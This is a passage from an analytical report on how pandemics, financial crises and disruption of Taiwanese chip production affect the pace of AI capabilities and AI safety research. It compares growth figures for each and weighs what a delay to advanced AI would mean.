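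The timing of the field's growth fits the success of large language models more closely than it fits the pandemic. GPT-3 persuaded many technical researchers that powerful AI might arrive sooner than they had thought, and it gave them a system whose failures they could study. The number of technical safety organisations then grew rapidly in 2021 and 2022. Policymakers and the public took more notice after ChatGPT, and many policy and advocacy organisations were founded from 2023 onwards. Safety's share of conference papers also rose fastest in this period, from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 4.2 percent in 2024.

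Founders started eight AI safety policy and advocacy groups from 2020 to 2022, one fewer than in the three years before. The pandemic could have recruited people to safety work by making global catastrophes seem more real, and Kokotajlo similarly suggested that a catastrophe would draw attention to helpful projects. If so, policy and advocacy groups should have multiplied first, since they need the least technical training and deal most directly with preparedness.

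### Safety work compared with capabilities work

The number of AI safety papers grew faster in percentage terms than the number of other AI papers during the pandemic years. The table compares the available growth rates, though they cover different periods.

| Measure | Period | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at the three conferences | 2019–2022 | 75% |
| Other papers at the three conferences | 2019–2022 | 22% |
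| Technical safety staff (FTEs) | 2010–2025 | 21% |
| Machine-learning researchers at five large companies | June 2019–June 2020 | 27% |
| Training compute of notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 310% |

The growth rate for safety papers is high partly because the count started at only nine. Excluding 2019, safety papers grew by an average of 36 percent a year from 2020 to 2022, compared with 17 percent for other papers. The staff figures show no clear gain for safety, since research staff at the five companies grew at least as fast on average as the safety field. Training compute grew faster than every measure of people or papers.

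Safety research fell further behind the rest of AI in absolute numbers. From 2019 to 2022, the yearly number of safety papers at the three conferences rose by 39, while the number of other papers rose by 2,258. Those other papers include work on fairness and reliability, so not all of them advanced capabilities. Still, the rest of AI gained far more researchers each year than the whole safety field employed.

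It is debatable whether the ratio or the absolute gap between safety and capabilities research matters more. A good method for aligning one model might work for many others, so safety researchers may not need to match every capabilities paper with one of their own. On that view, a safety field that grows from 50 people to 200 has made progress even if thousands have joined capabilities research. But some safety research, such as testing each new model for dangerous abilities, has to expand as developers release more models.

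Anthropic's founding added to both safety and capabilities work, and people in the field still disagree about which gained more. The company employed many safety researchers and gave them access to large models, which few universities could do. It also trained and sold models that competed with OpenAI's, and most of the money it raised in 2022 was meant for building and studying such models.

Little evidence from the period when lockdowns should have mattered most suggests that they favoured safety work. Between the 2020 and 2021 conferences, safety papers increased by 19 percent and other papers by 27 percent. The counts are so small that the true change in safety's share of papers could have been a 44 percent fall or a 58 percent rise. The evidence that lockdowns harmed safety work is slightly more specific, because it includes the cancelled workshops and the drop in papers from safety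 organisations, but missing records could account for most of that drop.

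## Whether the result applies to a harsher crisis or to AI in 2026

During the pandemic, the output of AI papers fell six months to a year behind its earlier trend, and the record for training compute fell about eight months behind before catching up. We can expect a similarly short delay in another crisis only if whatever protected AI in 2020 protects it again. Some of that protection came from the nature of AI research, and the rest came from the nature of COVID-19 and how governments responded to it.

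### What protected AI in 2020

AI researchers could work from home again in another crisis as long as power and networks stayed up. AI also has wealthy backers and can be useful in an emergency. According to an article from Stanford HAI, a vaccine arrived in record time partly because AI sped up the analysis of protein structures. That probably overstates AI's role, because Moderna had settled on its vaccine's design by mid-January 2020, drawing on years of research into related coronaviruses. But investors put far more money into AI for drug discovery that year, so the hope that AI would help was enough to attract funding.

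COVID-19 was unusual in sparing most people of working age. *Increases in Health-Related Workplace Absenteeism Among Workers in Essential Critical Infrastructure Occupations* (Groenewold, Burrer and colleagues, 2020) used a monthly survey of American households to estimate what share of full-time workers missed work because of illness, injury or quarantine. In April 2020 the share was 2.2 percent, close to the average of the previous five years. In computing and mathematics it was 1.1 percent, half the February figure, though that drop could be due to chance. Absence rose clearly above normal only in a few jobs that are hard to do from home, such as factory production, where it reached 3.7 percent instead of the usual 2.3. The survey did not count people who stayed home to look after children.

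Power stations and networks kept running because so few people were absent. Governments replaced much of the income that people and companies lost. Taiwan had fewer than 1,000 confirmed cases in all of 2020, and its chip factories stayed open. A harsher crisis could remove any of these conditions.

### A pandemic that keeps essential workers at home

A much deadlier virus could keep healthy people away from work through fear alone. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) call such an outbreak a "Wildfire" pandemic in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*. The paper's online summary warns that societies will collapse if too many essential workers die or refuse to work.

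Before COVID-19, several surveys asked public employees whether they would come to work during an influenza pandemic. For *The analysis of factors affecting municipal employees' willingness to report to work*, von Gottberg, Krumm and colleagues (2016) surveyed the staff of a large German city. About 11 percent said they would not, or would rather not, come in even if their employer required it, and 20 percent said so if the employer only asked. *Characterizing hospital workers' willingness to report to duty in an influenza pandemic* reports higher figures for staff at an American hospital, 18 percent if required and 28 percent if asked.

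*Will the NHS continue to function in an influenza pandemic?*, a British survey, estimates that as many as 85.6 percent of health workers might stay away from work in at least one of the difficult situations it described. Absence would reach that level only if all the situations arose together, and people may not do what they say they would. Absence in 2020 was far lower than such surveys suggest, but COVID-19 did not show how people would react to a virus that killed many workers.

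Some services can't lose many staff. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) reports that a refinery would have to shut if it lost 30 percent of its staff, and that a water treatment plant needs about 90 percent of its staff to keep running. By that standard, absence at the level of the German survey could threaten the water supply before anyone fell ill. The 90 percent threshold may be too strict, however. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues report in *Developing back-up plans to protect vital sectors in catastrophic pandemics* that staff shortages during COVID-19 affected operations at a third of American water utilities, which managed the disruption.

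Mulhall and colleagues also report that rice yields in Liberia fell by 12 percent during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, largely because people feared infection. Ebola is deadlier than COVID-19 but infected a much smaller share of the population, so a virus as deadly as Ebola and as contagious as COVID-19 could do far more damage.

For AI, the most dangerous absences would be in the electricity industry. Control-room operators work close together, so one infection can send a whole shift into quarantine. Mulhall and colleagues warn that a power company without good plans could run out of operators within weeks. They estimate that vital workers in the United States would need about 29 million highly protective respirators in the first three months. Hospital, military and national stockpiles hold about 860,000, and supplies at shops, manufacturers and other workplaces bring the total to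 only 6.6 million.

The shortage might ease, because the national stockpile alone could probably protect the workers needed to make more respirators. Power companies can also house operators on site, as New York's grid operator did in the spring of 2020.

Nobody knows how many absent workers an electricity grid can tolerate. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) notes that most research on grid failures deals with extreme weather or cyberattacks. For *Current Data Gaps in Modeling Essential Worker Absenteeism Due to COVID-19* (2020), White, Schlegelmilch and colleagues worked with a Chicago power company and found too little data to model absence precisely.

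Computing power would therefore probably be the first of the four inputs to fail. Most data centres had trouble keeping enough operators and technicians even before COVID-19, according to Mulhall and colleagues, and backup generators stop when their fuel runs out. Large clusters also need frequent repairs, as Meta found when it trained OPT-175B. If technicians stayed away but the grid kept working, large training runs would probably stall while researchers at home continued with smaller experiments. If the grid failed, nearly all AI research would stop.

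Deaths among researchers would cause a longer delay. If the virus killed a tenth of them, their number would take about five months to recover, assuming it grew by 27 percent a year, the rate that Page and Heston estimated for five large companies. Replacing experienced researchers would take longer.

### A crisis without a financial rescue

In a deep recession without government support, money would run out first, as in Hwang's AI winter scenario, while existing machines could keep running. The modern AI industry has never been through such a recession, so there is no direct evidence of how large the funding cuts would be.

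A fall in funding would delay AI by less than it delayed investment, because most of the chips and staff would still be there. *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience* (Yeh, 2026) cites the 2026 AI Index's estimate that AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a lack of money halved the computing power added in one year, the total would grow 2.15-fold that year, which the delay formula converts to a delay of about four months. If companies added nothing, the delay would be a full year.

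Researchers' time would probably be the next input to shrink. Start-ups that depend on new investment would lay off staff, while companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay theirs from profits. The field would also lose ideas if companies cut unusual research, as Uber did when it closed its AI laboratory. But other companies could buy bankrupt companies' chips cheaply, so some of the lost computing capacity would return to use.

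### A halt in Taiwanese chip production

TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, according to the AI Index figures in Yeh's article. A blockade of Taiwan could cut off most of the supply without damaging any factory. The crisis would still be non-destructive, but the experience of COVID-19 would provide little evidence about its effect on AI progress.

TSMC has opened factories in the United States and Japan, but they lag behind those in Taiwan. *台灣為何無可取代？* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese news article based on foreign reports, describes the overseas factories as a backup for older generations of chips. Nearly all of TSMC's capacity for its newest chips is in Taiwan, and replacing it would take years. *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, an opinion column in The Straits Times, adds that chips made in the United States still go to Taiwan for packaging.

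Neither article includes a model of the delay to AI. At the growth rate in the AI Index, each year without any new chips would put AI's total computing power another year behind. Factories elsewhere would make up some of the shortfall, but existing chips would wear out.

The 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz tested a smaller part of this dependence. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian strikes damaged Qatar's main gas complex, and shipping through the strait largely stopped. Simorre (2026) calculates in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* that Qatari gas had supplied about 16 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2025. Qatar had also supplied 86 percent of Taiwan's imported helium, which chipmakers need for cooling and finding leaks.

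TSMC told Simorre in April that it had seen "no significant impact at this stage". Other countries sent Taiwan gas, including some shipments originally meant for Japan and South Korea. Taiwan's state-owned gas importer expected to pay about $6.5 billion extra for fuel by June or July, and the government kept most of the higher cost off electricity bills. Chipmakers also found helium elsewhere, and TSMC had expanded its recycling after earlier shortages.

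Later figures show no sign of a long stoppage. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's exports rose 44.2 percent in the first eight months of 2026, and that data-processing machines made up a third of them. In September, the head of the island's chip industry association expected the industry's revenue to grow by more than 40 percent that year (Khaleej Times, *Taiwan chip industry sees revenue soaring 40% in 2026 despite headwinds*, 2026). Both figures depend partly on prices, so they could hide a modest loss of output.

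The Hormuz crisis is some evidence that AI can survive a supply shock better than other industries. Simorre's industry contacts expected chipmakers in a longer crisis to serve their most valuable customers first and leave makers of cars and consumer electronics short of chips. But as in 2020, the government absorbed much of the cost and the chip factories were undamaged. Taiwan could also buy from other suppliers, but a blockade would keep their ships out.

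### The AI industry in 2020 and 2026

The table compares the industry then and now. The 2026 spending figure is an estimate by the rating agency Moody's, reported in Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026). The chip revenue share comes from The News International's *Global semiconductor market set to pass $1tn in 2026*. Epoch AI estimated the power of the largest AI data centre. Anthropic produced the figure for AI-led research, using its own models to rate the work.

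| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | about $95 billion by Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft, for all purposes | roughly $650 billion by the largest cloud companies, for AI infrastructure in the United States |
| Power used by a leading AI cluster | about 3 megawatts for the GPUs in Microsoft's cluster for OpenAI | about 946 megawatts for the largest AI data centre |
| AI chips' share of chip industry revenue | under 2 percent, counting Nvidia's data-centre sales | about half |
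| Share of AI research and development led by AI | practically none | 26 percent at Anthropic |

Growth in spending has made AI more vulnerable to a financial crisis. In 2020, a large technology company could have paid for a record-setting training run with a small part of its budget. AI infrastructure now costs so much that investors' doubts about future profits could slow construction even without a recession.

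AI also now depends more on new data centres. If computing power grows 3.3 times a year, about 70 percent of it is less than a year old, so a halt in construction would quickly reduce growth. Developers once made up for slow growth in computing power by training for longer, but this would be harder now. GPT-4's training run was about six times as long as GPT-3's. A run six times as long as GPT-4's would last about 20 months, and the model could be out of date before it was finished.

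The largest data centre uses nearly as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces, which makes AI a more obvious target for rationing in an emergency. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires new data centres above a certain size to be ready for grid operators to cut their power when supply runs short. Some data centres have their own gas turbines, but those need fuel deliveries or a working pipeline.

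A shortage of computer memory leaves the industry with little room for further disruption. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor so that data can move quickly. Making it takes much more factory capacity per unit of storage than making ordinary memory. As manufacturers moved production to high-bandwidth memory, ordinary memory became scarce, and its price rose by about 172 percent during 2025. Most of the world's 2026 capacity for high-bandwidth memory already had buyers, according to The News International.

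The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 came largely from disrupted supply, but managers at the investment company BlackRock, quoted by Axios, attribute the recent price rises to demand, driven partly by spending on data centres. A fall in demand would therefore ease the shortage somewhat, and AI companies could still buy all the memory they wanted after a modest funding cut. Losing supply would be worse than in 2020, because there is no spare production to replace it.

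Memory production is also concentrated. Two South Korean companies dominate it, according to Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026). The Global Taiwan Institute found that South Korea faced more immediate shortages of helium and other materials during the Hormuz crisis than Taiwan did. A disruption in South Korea could delay AI clusters even if TSMC delivered every processor on time.

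Other changes have made AI less exposed to a chip shortage. AI chips were a minor product for chipmakers in 2020, but AI companies are now among their most valuable customers, so chipmakers would probably cut their supply last. AI companies also have far more chips in use. In an emergency they could move some of these from serving customers to research, though they would lose revenue.

AI systems could also replace some of the researchers' time lost to illness or school closures. Anthropic's figure for research led by AI rose very quickly from below 1 percent in February 2026, but it covers work that people still supervised. In an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues in July, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the scientists who originally did the projects rejected both results.

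If AI takes over more of the research, the field will need fewer healthy people but more electricity and chips. That would help in a repeat of COVID-19, when computers kept running but people lost working hours. A pandemic that damaged the grid, however, would set research back further, because researchers who rely on AI to write their code would lose it when the data centres stopped.

### Safety work in a harsher crisis

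The safety field is much larger than it was in 2020, and more of its work takes place inside AI companies or depends on their models. This gives safety researchers more computing power, but it also means a crisis at a few companies could interrupt much of the field. The size of this risk is uncertain because there is no reliable count of how many safety researchers work at AI companies.

A financial crisis could hurt safety work more than capabilities work. Companies short of money might cut research that doesn't lead to a product, although safety teams that test models before release would be harder to cut. Independent safety groups depend on a few donors whose wealth is often tied to technology. For example, Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. A crash could therefore reduce funding for both AI companies and the groups that study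 their risks. The safety field kept growing after FTX collapsed in 2022, but other donors still had money then and might not in a general financial crisis.

A halt in Taiwanese chip production is the most plausible way for a crisis to give safety researchers extra time. Training ever larger models requires new chips, while much safety research can be done on existing models. Researchers could spend a year studying those models without larger ones appearing. The benefit would be smaller if companies short of chips moved them from safety teams to serving customers, or if capabilities researchers responded by finding more efficient ways to train models.

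A deadly pandemic would probably give no such advantage. Safety and capabilities researchers need the same electricity and data centres, and safety has fewer experienced people to lose. If a tenth of the researchers in each field died, the loss would equal five months of growth at the rate Page and Heston found for large companies, but between six and seven months at the safety field's long-run growth rate of 21 percent a year. The safety field has recently grown faster than that, so the difference could be smaller or reversed.

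### Arguments about catastrophes and AI timelines

Most published views on how a catastrophe would affect the arrival of advanced AI, including Kokotajlo's brainstorm, rest on little data. He also noted in 2020 that all the hardware for AI research depended on a handful of locations. He inferred that a country could control AI research by controlling chip production, but the same concentration means a local disaster could delay AI everywhere.

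*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying advanced AI would reduce the danger from AI by allowing more time for alignment research, but would also leave humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. On this view, a delay is worthwhile only if the risk from AI is large compared with all other risks to humanity's survival. A catastrophe would be a poor way to gain that time, since it could itself be one of those other dangers.

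The paper also mentions hardware overhang, in which enough computing power is already available to run advanced AI as soon as someone develops the software. A crisis that kept researchers from working but left chip factories open could create an overhang, and progress might then be unusually fast once they returned. There is little sign of this during the pandemic, when AI researchers kept working and were often short of chips. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would have the opposite effect, since algorithms could improve while hardware stayed scarce.

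A catastrophe might even speed AI up. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) argues that disasters that make war more likely could lead nations to race to build AGI. COVID-19 provides at most weak support for this. Rivalry with China was one motive for the American chip subsidies, but no government is known to have started an AGI project because of the virus. A blockade of Taiwan would be a stronger test because it would make AI chips scarce and give the United States and China more reason to race.
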